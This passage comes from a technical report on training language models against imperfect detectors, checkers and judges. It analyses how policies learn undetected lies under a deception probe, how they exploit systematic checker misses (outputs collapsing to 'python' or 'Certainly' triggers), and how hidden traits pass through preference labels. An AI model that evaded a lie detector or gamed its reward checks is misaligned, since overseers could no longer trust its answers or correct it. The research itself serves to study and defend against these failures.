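SOLiD-Defer, a variant that rejects flagged responses without review, is closer to the pipeline in this report, where no one checks the detector's output. Cundy and Gleave calculated that it would save 48,600 reviews in a dataset of 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful responses if the detector caught 80% of the lies and wrongly flagged 1% of the truthful responses. But a truthful response that the detector flags gets −1, the same score as a flagged lie. If the detector flags both responses in a pair, each has a 50% chance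 of being preferred. If it flags only the truthful one, the lie is preferred 95% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave's first tests suggested that this could backfire, with deception rising again at catch rates above 90% as false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see this effect. Even with a transferred detector that flagged about half of truthful responses, SOLiD-Defer produced policies about as honest as the standard method's.

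Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose the detector catches 99% of lies, flags half of truthful responses, and makes its errors independently within each pair. The lie is then preferred in about 31% of pairs, up from 13% with review. These labels are very noisy, but the truthful response is still preferred more than twice as often as the lie, and random errors can average out as they do when training a detector. However, the result depends on the dataset. Every pair in DolusChat contains one truthful and one deceptive response, so a false alarm can never produce a pair of two truthful responses, as most false alarms would in an ordinary pool.

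### Do larger models make detectors safer to use?

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested this kind of oversight on larger models. With a matched detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of the trained policy's responses that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. These shares are far above 1% partly because the researchers measured them on the policy's own responses and used a threshold of 0.999 for every model, regardless of the threshold they had used in training.

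The result holds under favorable conditions. The detector and policy learned from the same dataset, the standard method sent flagged responses to a reliable reviewer, and a penalty kept each policy close to its starting point, with a target KL divergence of 0.15. The 405-billion-parameter figure comes from a single training run. The decline was clear at catch rates of 80% or more but less certain at lower rates.

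Better detection explains only part of the decline. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, and the largest less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a model's honesty just before reinforcement learning predicted its final honesty about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. The trend is still encouraging, because larger reward models could have become better at rewarding the lies the detector missed.

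### From flags to pairs

In a pipeline without reviewers, the detector's flags determine the order of each preference pair. One simple rule is to sample two responses to each prompt and keep them only if the detector flags exactly one. The flagged response becomes the rejected one and the other the chosen one.

Suppose 20% of the responses in the pool are bad, the two draws are independent, and the detector has a catch rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags 170 bad ones and 24 good ones, and it passes 30 bad ones and 776 good ones. A rejected response is therefore bad 87.6% of the time (170 out of 194), and a chosen response is good 96.3% of the time (776 out of 806). Multiplying these gives the share of pairs in the right order, 84.4%. The other combinations follow in the same way:

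| Rejected response | Chosen response | Share of pairs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | 84.4% | Correct order |
| Good | Bad | 0.5% | Inverted order |
| Good | Good | 11.9% | No real difference in quality |
| Bad | Bad | 3.3% | No real difference in quality |

Inverted pairs are rare because they require both a false alarm and a miss. Pairs with no real difference require only one error, and they make up 15.2% of the total. These pairs mostly add noise if the errors are random, but if the detector tends to flag long responses, for example, the pairs of two good responses teach the policy to write shorter ones.

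The same calculation shows what a mismatched detector would do without reviewers. This table uses the false-alarm rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured at a 90% catch rate, and again assumes that 20% of the pool is bad:

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Correct order | Inverted | No real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, Llama | 0.3% | 96.3% | under 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Matched, Qwen | 1.9% | 89.9% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
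| Transferred, Llama (worst case) | 14% | 59.9% | 1.1% | 39.0% |
| Transferred, Qwen (worst case) | 67% | 23.4% | 5.3% | 71.4% |

All four detectors catch the same share of bad responses, but nearly three-quarters of the preference pairs from the last one compare responses of equal quality.

The detector's flags are also less reliable when a smaller share of the pool is bad. Developers often add extra bad examples to the seed so that the detector has enough to learn from, which can make its flags look more reliable than they will be on the pool. If only 5% of the pool is bad, the detector that catches 85% of bad responses and wrongly flags 3% of good ones orders only 59% of pairs correctly, down from 84.4%. In nearly all the other pairs, the two responses don't really differ in quality.

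These figures also help with choosing a threshold. In a pool with 20% bad responses, a catch rate of 91% with 1% false alarms gives 94% correctly ordered pairs, and 2.2% of the chosen responses are bad. Lowering the threshold to catch 99%, with 10% false alarms, cuts the share of bad chosen responses to 0.3%, but only 71% of pairs are correctly ordered. The lower threshold makes sense if bad chosen responses do much more harm than wasted pairs. Neither threshold helps with a fault that the detector scores as good.

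### How selection favors the blind spot

The ideal detector from the running example raises no false alarms and catches every fault except wrong dates. Suppose the developer applies it to a pool with the same mix as the seed, where 18% of responses have an ordinary fault, 2% have a wrong date and 80% have no fault. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags the 180 with ordinary faults and passes the other 820, including all 20 with wrong dates.

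Wrong dates therefore appear in 2.4% of the chosen responses (20 out of 820), compared with 2% of the pool and none of the rejected responses. The detector hasn't sought out wrong dates. Removing the other faults has simply left a smaller group in which wrong dates take up a larger share:

share among chosen responses = share in the pool / (1 − share flagged)

The increase is small here because the detector flags only 18% of the pool. If it flagged half, the share of wrong dates would double to 4%.

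The order is correct in 97.6% of these pairs, and none are inverted. In the other 2.4%, the chosen response has a wrong date and the rejected one has an ordinary fault. If the policy learned to reproduce the chosen responses exactly, its overall fault rate would fall from 20% to 2.4%, but its rate of wrong dates would rise.

False alarms make the preference for wrong dates more direct, because they cause some good responses to be rejected. The detector with an 85% catch rate misses 30 bad responses in every 1,000. Suppose 20 of them are the wrong dates and 10 are ordinary faults. Among 10,000 pairs, about 217 then rank a wrong date above an ordinary fault, and about 31 rank a wrong date above a falsely flagged good response. No pair ranks a good response above a wrong date, because the detector never flags wrong dates and only flagged responses are rejected. For ordinary faults, correctly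 ordered pairs outnumber inverted ones by 550 to one, so only the mistakes on ordinary faults average out.

Treating the responses as independent draws is a simplification, because a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it in every answer to the same prompt. If both responses in a pair contain the same wrong date and one also has an ordinary fault, the preference depends on the ordinary fault, and the selection effect is weaker.

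### Rewriting instead of pairing

In the rewriting method that Xiao and colleagues used for image descriptions, the chosen response is a corrected copy of the rejected one, so errors the detector misses remain in both.

Suppose a description mentions a dog that isn't in the picture and also says the wrong person is holding an umbrella. If the detector flags only the dog, the rewrite removes the dog and keeps the umbrella mistake. DPO compares how much the policy has raised the probability of each response, so the effects of the umbrella sentence, which is in both responses, largely cancel out. They may not cancel completely, because the probability of a sentence depends on the text before it. Training then pushes the policy away from inventing dogs and has little direct effect on the umbrella mistake.

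If the developer had paired two separate descriptions, one with the dog and one with the umbrella mistake, the umbrella mistake would appear only in the chosen response, and training would favor it. Rewriting avoids this, but the detector still misses the same mistakes. A response that contains only such mistakes is never flagged or rewritten, so it produces no pair.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a policy on GPT-4V feedback that lacked the detailed lists of faults. That policy mentioned nonexistent objects in 17.0% of its responses, compared with 5.3% for the full method, but it also covered more of the objects in the images (53.6% compared with 47.3%). The experiment changed both the source of the feedback and its level of detail, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from rewriting.

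Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the detector flags a true statement, the second model may delete or change it, and the pair then rewards the policy for leaving out a correct detail. The second model may also add a new mistake while correcting an old one, and training favors the new mistake because it appears only in the chosen response. Running the detector again on the rewrites would catch some of these new mistakes, but not the kinds it consistently misses.

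## Training the policy: which detector errors slow it and which it learns to exploit

The shares of wrong flags and inverted pairs describe the detector's output before training begins. How these errors affect the policy depends on what it can learn from them. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal because they contain no pattern to learn, while systematic errors can teach the policy a new habit.

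### Why random errors mostly slow training

Suppose an unflagged response earns a reward of 1 and a flagged one earns 0. If the detector has a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate m, and its errors are random, a good response earns 1 − a on average and a bad one earns m. One formula covers both:

average reward = m + (1 − a − m) × (1 if the response is good, 0 if it is bad)

The first term, m, adds the same amount to every response's reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This leaves the true difference between good and bad responses, multiplied by 1 − a − m, the same factor by which random errors weaken the seed's labels.

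For the detector that catches 85% of bad responses and falsely flags 3% of good ones, the factor is 0.82. In a large group where 20% of responses are bad, the average reward is 0.806. Good responses earn an average of 0.164 more than that, and bad ones earn 0.656 less. With a perfect detector, the differences would be 0.2 and 0.8.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also depends on the error rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. In their simplified model, the share of bad responses, p, changes at a rate proportional to:

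−(1 − a − m) / s × p²(1 − p)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only 1 − a − m can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of training. If it is positive, bad responses gradually disappear, and a weaker signal only slows this down (training takes roughly twice as many steps at 0.5). If it is zero, the policy drifts. If it is negative, bad responses take over.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 programming problems and randomly corrupted the results of the unit tests that checked its programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. Afterward, it solved:

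| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | 1 − a − m | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of training changed where the theory predicted. But the runs made only two passes over the data, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

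Misses (accepting wrong programs) did more harm than false alarms (rejecting correct ones) at the same signal strength (14.6% against 16.0%). The likely reason is that training slows as the standard deviation of the rewards, s, grows. When the model solves 13% of problems and the checker makes only false alarms, few programs earn a reward, and s is about 0.19. When the checker instead accepts 70% of wrong programs, s is about 0.44, so training starts at less than half the speed. The order should reverse late in training, when nearly all responses are good, because false alarms then keep s from shrinking and slow progress.

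The prediction that noisy runs catch up also assumes that nothing holds the policy back. Many developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model, equal to β times the KL divergence between the two. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, some bad responses always remain, and how many depends on the error rates. Without the division by the standard deviation, the best policy has a simple form:

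odds of a bad response = odds under the reference × exp(−(1 − a − m) / β)

If 20% of the reference model's responses are bad and β is 0.25, training with a perfect detector reduces bad responses to 0.5%. Training with a detector whose 1 − a − m is 0.5 reduces them only to 3.3%, and further training doesn't lower that figure.

### How much random noise policies tolerate

Experiments with random errors have found everything from almost no damage to complete collapse. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report results near the mild end in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. To add noise, they inverted the test results for entire groups of answers, chosen at random. Late in training, the model's average score was 89.0% without noise. It stayed within one point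 of that at noise rates up to 20%, but was two points lower at 30% and much lower at 40%. The test set had only 90 problems, so these estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

A detector's random errors are more likely to affect single responses than whole groups, and errors in single responses seem to be more harmful. At a noise rate of 10%, inverting whole groups lowered the model's best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while inverting single responses lowered it to 86.4%. A second model showed the same pattern, although Plesner and colleagues ran the single-response tests only once or twice per model.

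The difference probably comes from how GRPO adjusts rewards. Inverting every reward in a group exactly reverses the group's adjusted scores, so at a noise rate of 10%, one group in ten cancels the effect of another, and 80% of the signal remains on average. An error on a single response also changes the group's average and standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are correct, they normally earn the same reward and have no effect on training. If the checker wrongly rejects one, that answer gets an adjusted score of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Such errors make training less stable, though they don't push it in a consistent direction.

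The studies that Gupta and Joshi review include more extreme results. In one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions. Without noise, it reached 75.9%. In the same study, a Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% inverted, although 1 − a − m was still 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and task.

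Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this disagreement to the training setups. The study with the largest losses used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. It also left out clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

Results also depend on the choice of model. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test when its rewards were random, close to the 29.1 points it gained from correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. The high tolerance for noise that some studies report may therefore reflect what Qwen models already know more than how much noise training can withstand.

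### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

Random errors also poorly represent gaps in a teacher's knowledge, especially if the policy has the same gaps. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested errors from such shared gaps by replacing the answer key for a set of mathematics problems with wrong answers from the policy's own starting model. An earlier study had used the same answers and found little harm. Zhu and Kang checked them, found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and removed 16.4% of the problems, leaving 12,769.

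A policy trained only on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on a standard test than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Across five tests, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was.

The policy learned the wrong answers easily because it already tended to give them. It earned 149% more reward from the wrong answer key than another policy earned from the correct key, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Given several attempts at each problem, the trained policy solved fewer than the starting model.

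Methods designed for noisy rewards didn't help. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO with half of the answer key wrong, including a correction for random errors that used the true error rates. All five scored 3 to 7 points lower than standard GRPO trained with correct answers. Natural errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found and corrected 372 faulty examples in a set of 600 database questions with human-written answers. Five models trained on the original set were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected set.

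Gupta and Joshi classify these as errors the policy can't exploit, because each wrong answer earns a reward on only one question. The policy has no trick that works on every question, but it is still rewarded for mistakes it was already likely to make, such as giving the same wrong date as its teacher. This is worse than a weak signal.

Misses do less harm when they don't match anything the policy tends to do. In another study from the review, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps.

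### When DPO stalls

Unreliable labels can also prevent DPO from improving a policy at all. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small models to imitate unreliable human supervisors. One small model wrote example answers to train a larger model. A second small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and its choices served as the preference data for several rounds of DPO. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

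Fine-tuning on the flawed examples worked fairly well, and the larger models became more accurate than the small models that had supervised them. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. On the mathematics task, DPO improved the model when Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons with correct ones.

They traced the problem to β, which controls how far DPO can move the policy from its reference. A small β allows large changes, which worked best when the comparisons were correct. When the comparisons were unreliable, a small β let the policy learn the labeler's mistakes, so only a large β gave any improvement. But a large β also kept the policy from unlearning errors it had picked up from the flawed examples.

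The same comparisons were more useful for repairing the examples. In each round, Ye and colleagues asked the unreliable labeler to choose between an existing example and a new answer from a fine-tuned model. They replaced up to 15% of the examples this way and trained a new model from scratch. This method outperformed DPO on all three tasks, and it did so again when people working under time limits supplied the examples and comparisons. The study didn't test on-policy reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether GRPO would stall in the same way.

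### Delay, plateau and collapse

An error can do much more damage if the policy can cause it on almost any prompt. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so they could add one kind of error at a time and track the policy's true accuracy. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 7 billion for 500 steps, sampling four answers to each of 64 questions per step. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy.

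Egashira and colleagues distinguish three ways in which errors can affect training. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends close to where it would have with a perfect checker. In a plateau, it improves and then stops at a clearly lower level. In a collapse, its true accuracy falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows accuracy on new sums after training, in percent:

| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
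|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

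Random errors mostly slowed training, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Random false alarms hurt OLMo more than random misses did, while misses hurt Qwen slightly more. Rad and colleagues' finding that misses do more harm therefore doesn't hold for every model.

Systematic false alarms also only delayed training, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned to solve the sums. But a policy can't avoid the false alarms if the detector rejects every response on some subject, so it gets no useful signal about that subject.

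Systematic misses were far more harmful. When the checker accepted nearly right answers, it was accepting almost every answer from the policy by about step 50. All four answers to a question then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences to learn from and progress stopped. In the "Certainly" case, the policy learned to open with that word but still reasoned mostly correctly. In the "python" case, it learned to write text that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result.

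The results were similar across three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters. These errors are artificial, but policies have also learned to exploit misses in real AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe one case in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase, and another in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

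Two properties of a trigger, meaning the feature that makes the checker accept a wrong answer, help explain these results. The initial trigger frequency is the share of the policy's responses that contain the trigger before training. The conditional advantage measures whether those responses tend to be better or worse than the others:

conditional advantage = average of A over the responses that contain the trigger

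A is the adjusted score that GRPO would give the response if the checker made no mistakes. For example, in a group with two right and two wrong answers, A is +1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones. A trigger's conditional advantage is then −1 if it appears only in the wrong answers and zero if it appears in one right and one wrong answer.

Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, training a separate OLMo model for each. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's answers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

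| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. The policy used them more and more, but they fit naturally into correct solutions. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the common ones spread and ruined the policy's reasoning, while the policy stopped using the rare ones. For example, the common phrase "reason step by" led the policy to repeat its instructions instead of solving the sum.

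When a trigger is rare, the policy has fewer chances to learn that using it earns reward. If the four answers to a question are independent, at least one contains "let me verify" in 22% of groups, and at least one contains "reason step by" in 42%. The policy is also learning to solve the sums, and if it improves fast enough, correct answers without the phrase replace the wrong answers that contain it.

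The checker's initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, but one left the policy at 68% and the other at 2%. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly right answers the checker accepted, by allowing only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker then made fewer errors at the start, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably does more harm because it consistently rewards errors in the same direction.

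The detector's error rate is an average over the responses the policy currently writes, and training changes those responses. The rate of random misses stays the same throughout training, but the rate of systematic misses can rise from a few percent to nearly 100%.

A trigger does less damage when it works less reliably. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but neither model fully collapsed. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit it, and training was nearly normal. A trick that always works earns an average reward of 1, which no policy can beat by solving the sums. If the trick works only half the time, it earns 0.5, and a policy soon earns more by solving most of the sums. A detector that catches half the uses of a trick may therefore be much safer than one that catches none.

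Some triggers never appear in the model's output during training. For example, a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the error did not affect it.

Occasional correct rewards can limit the damage. When a perfect checker was used on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. With "python", the policy still collapsed unless the perfect checker was used on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

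### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave studied the same problem with a detector trained on a seed. They used all of DolusChat, about 65,000 pairs. Its labels are correct by construction, so any harm to the policy comes from the detector's mistakes rather than a teacher's.

The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a probe for Llama-3.1-8B. They labeled the remaining pairs with the SOLiD scores (truth 1, flagged lie −1, unflagged lie 2). For DPO, they trained the policy directly on the resulting preferences. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the same preferences, then used it to score eight policy answers per prompt. The detector's flags therefore affected the GRPO policy only through the reward model.

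With GRPO, how often the trained policy deceived depended sharply on the detector's catch rate. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive, and nearly all of these escaped the detector used in training. In two runs, a catch rate of 57% led to deception in 93% of answers, and a catch rate of 95% led to deception in 8%. With DPO, deception rose only gradually as the catch rate fell, and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates. In one run with a catch rate of 82%, it was 15%.

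The reward scheme alone doesn't explain why GRPO policies became deceptive at these catch rates. If the detector catches a share c of lies, the average lie earns −c + 2(1 − c), or 2 − 3c. The truth earns 1, so lying at random earns more only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a catch rate of 57%, the average lie earns 0.29. But a policy can earn up to 2 per lie if it learns to write the kind that the detector misses.

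GRPO makes it easier for the policy to find lies the detector misses, because it scores the policy's own attempts. DPO trains on one fixed pair of responses per prompt, which makes it hard for the policy to learn what those lies have in common. Cundy and Gleave suggest that under DPO the policy instead learns roughly how often the labels favor lies overall.

With GRPO, the strength of the KL penalty, β, also made a large difference. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 produced policies that told undetected lies in about 90% of their answers. Raising β brought deception down toward zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model couldn't learn to recognize undetected lies in this case because there were so few of them.

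When Cundy and Gleave trained a more powerful reward model on the exact scores instead of the noisier preferences, GRPO produced deceptive policies even at somewhat higher catch rates. With this reward model, lowering the catch rate from 88% to 70% raised deception from about 25% to about 90%. The share of unflagged lies that the reward model recognized rose only from 35% to 55%. A reward model that learns the detector's decisions more accurately also learns its mistakes more accurately. However, in later tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, undetected deception fell as models grew.

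The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other settings. The experiments used one dataset and simulated labelers who preferred any lie they didn't recognize. In the main experiments, a reliable reviewer checked every flagged answer, so false alarms did no harm.

The favorable result for DPO also depends on the starting model, because DPO's limited exploration protects good behavior the policy already has but doesn't add what is missing. Llama-3.1-8B lied in about 22% of its answers before this training, so a method that changed it only moderately left it mostly honest. Ye and colleagues started from models with many errors, and a conservative method left those errors in place.

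### What happens to the wrong dates

In Cundy and Gleave's scheme, an unflagged lie received more reward than the truth. The incentive is weaker in the running example, because a response with a wrong date gets the same reward as a good one. Of every 1,000 responses the policy writes before training, the ideal detector flags the 180 with ordinary faults and passes the 20 with wrong dates.

A policy that learns only by selection drops the flagged kinds of response and keeps the others in proportion. It ends up with wrong dates in 2.4% of its responses, the same rate as in the chosen responses, and no other faults. In real training the proportions would shift. In the model of Rad and colleagues, GRPO favors whichever unflagged answer the policy already gives most often to a prompt, so training would make a wrong date rarer on prompts where the policy usually gives the right one, but permanent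 where it usually gives the wrong one.

The result is much worse if the policy learns to swap visible faults for wrong dates. For example, a policy that doesn't know why a treaty failed might stop inventing reasons, which the detector flags, and give a precise but invented date for its collapse. The total then depends on what replaces the 180 ordinary faults:

| What replaces the 180 ordinary faults | Wrong dates per 1,000 responses | Flagged responses |
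|---|---|---|
| The same mix as the unflagged responses | 24 | 0 |
| Half good responses, half wrong dates | 110 | 0 |
| Only wrong dates | 200 | 0 |

In the last row, the policy is as unreliable as it was before training, but the detector no longer flags anything. All three policies earn the same perfect reward, so the reward can't steer training toward the first.

The phrase experiments give some reason for optimism, because triggers that were rare at the start and had a strongly negative conditional advantage tended to die out, and wrong dates share both traits. But in those experiments, the policy could learn to solve nearly every sum, while a policy that lacks a fact may have no correct answer to learn. It could still avoid the flag honestly by leaving the claim out. Whether it does that or invents a date may depend on which it already does more often.

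Wrong dates can exceed 20% of responses if the detector also makes false alarms. Suppose it flags 3% of good responses but never flags a wrong date. Good responses earn 0.97 on average and wrong dates earn 1, so training favors wrong dates over correct answers. With a KL penalty, the odds of a wrong date relative to a good response grow by a factor of exp(0.03/β). Wrong dates settle at 3.3% of responses if β is 0.1 and at 33% if β is 0.01.

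## Traits that pass through labels that look correct

An expert with the right reference book can find every wrong date in the running example, because the teacher's label on each one is a mistake. But a teacher can also influence the policy without making mistakes. When two responses are equally good, a judge can mark either as chosen without being wrong. If its choices follow a pattern, the policy may learn that pattern. In recent experiments, these patterns carried traits unrelated to the responses, such as a fondness for cats.

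### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the original effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favorite more often. Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Later work, including *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), found weak transfer between different base models.

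The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how a model's weights can change. But Feng and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning, using 500,000 examples. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues cautioned that favorite animals are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

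### A judge that chooses between lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, the teacher writes the training text. A judge only chooses between texts the student wrote, so it has fewer ways to pass on a hidden signal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the judge's choices can still carry one.

They used two copies of the same open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge had a system prompt telling it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. It did not give verdicts. Instead, the researchers measured how much the prompt raised the probability that the judge assigned to each continuation:

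score = log-probability with the animal prompt − log-probability with a neutral prompt

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response. Magistrali and colleagues then trained the student in two ways, with DPO on up to 30,000 pairs or by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 of the chosen responses.

For a control model, they selected responses using only the neutral prompt. They also trained "swapped" models on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses reversed. If the labels carry the judge's preference, the student should favor the animal more than the control does after normal training and less after swapped training. The table shows the shifts relative to the control on multiple-choice questions about favorite animals. The paper gives no unit for them.

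| Judge's animal | Fine-tuning, normal | Fine-tuning, swapped | DPO, normal | DPO, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

All twelve shifts were in the expected direction, and for cats and lions, DPO had a much larger effect than fine-tuning. After DPO, the normal model gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the swapped model did on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas it did so on 52%, which is about chance.

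Magistrali and colleagues describe this channel as carrying one bit per pair, which fits the comparison between normal and swapped models, since they differ only in the order of each pair. But picking the best and worst of five continuations selects one of 20 possible ordered pairs, which can convey up to 4.3 bits. Subtracting the neutral score also removes most of what the judge would otherwise respond to, so the selected pairs reflect the animal prompt far more than an ordinary judge's choices would.

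A more realistic judge had much weaker and less consistent effects. When the researchers asked the prompted judge which of two continuations it preferred, the normal model favored the judge's animal more than the swapped model did on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the labels had mostly pushed the student the wrong way. When they added the animal prompt to a judge that had already acquired the preference through subliminal learning, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but 2% for cats.

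Magistrali and colleagues also ran a second round, in which the trained models wrote new continuations for the judge to score. With fine-tuning, the gap between the normal and swapped models grew for all three animals, including from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, it shrank for all three, including from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats and from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase.

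### A judge that scores the policy's own attempts

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a trait can also pass through GRPO, where the student learns only from scores on its own outputs. The students were small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the reward was the log-probability that a judge model assigned to each list. In the main experiment, the judge was the student's own base model, given a preference for one animal through either a system prompt or fine-tuning.

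Kim and Choi tested every combination of two student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which made 48 settings. They dropped two of these settings because the starting model too rarely followed the format rules.

Training changes a student's preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge's animal, so each run had a partner with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred the other animal in the pair. For sloths and lemurs, let B be the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 test items. The measure of transfer is then:

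transfer = ½ × (change in B with the sloth judge − change in B with the lemur judge)

In one setting, B fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth judge and 0.77 with the lemur judge over eight pairs of runs. Comparing the paired runs gives a transfer of +0.09, in the direction of the judge's preference. Without the lemur runs, the sloth judge would seem to have made the student like sloths less.

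Kim and Choi found statistically reliable transfer in 18 of the 46 settings, always in the judge's direction. The judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Six of the 18 settings used numbers, which can't contain those letters, but the prompts also biased the judges toward larger or smaller numbers.

To check that these biases caused the transfer, Kim and Choi rewarded both students in a pair with the average of the two judges' scores, which removes only the difference between the judges. In the two settings they tried, transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, although the students changed about as much overall. Replacing the scores in each group with their ranks did not remove the transfer, so the order of the responses was enough to transmit the trait.

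Transfer was much weaker when the judge was a different model:

| Judge | Settings | Reliable transfer | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own base model | 46 | 18 | 0.016 |
| Similar-sized model from the other family | 46 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, same family | 8 | 0 | −0.007 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, other family | 8 | 0 | 0.012 |

In the eight settings used for the larger judges, the student's own model had averaged 0.041. The counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because every setting with reliable transfer had at least 16 pairs of runs, while the comparisons between judges used eight. But judges from the other family also averaged 0.010 lower over the same runs, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.014. (The interval just includes zero if every setting counts equally.) These judges had their own biases but favored different lists, so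 their scores didn't consistently push the student toward the judge's animal.

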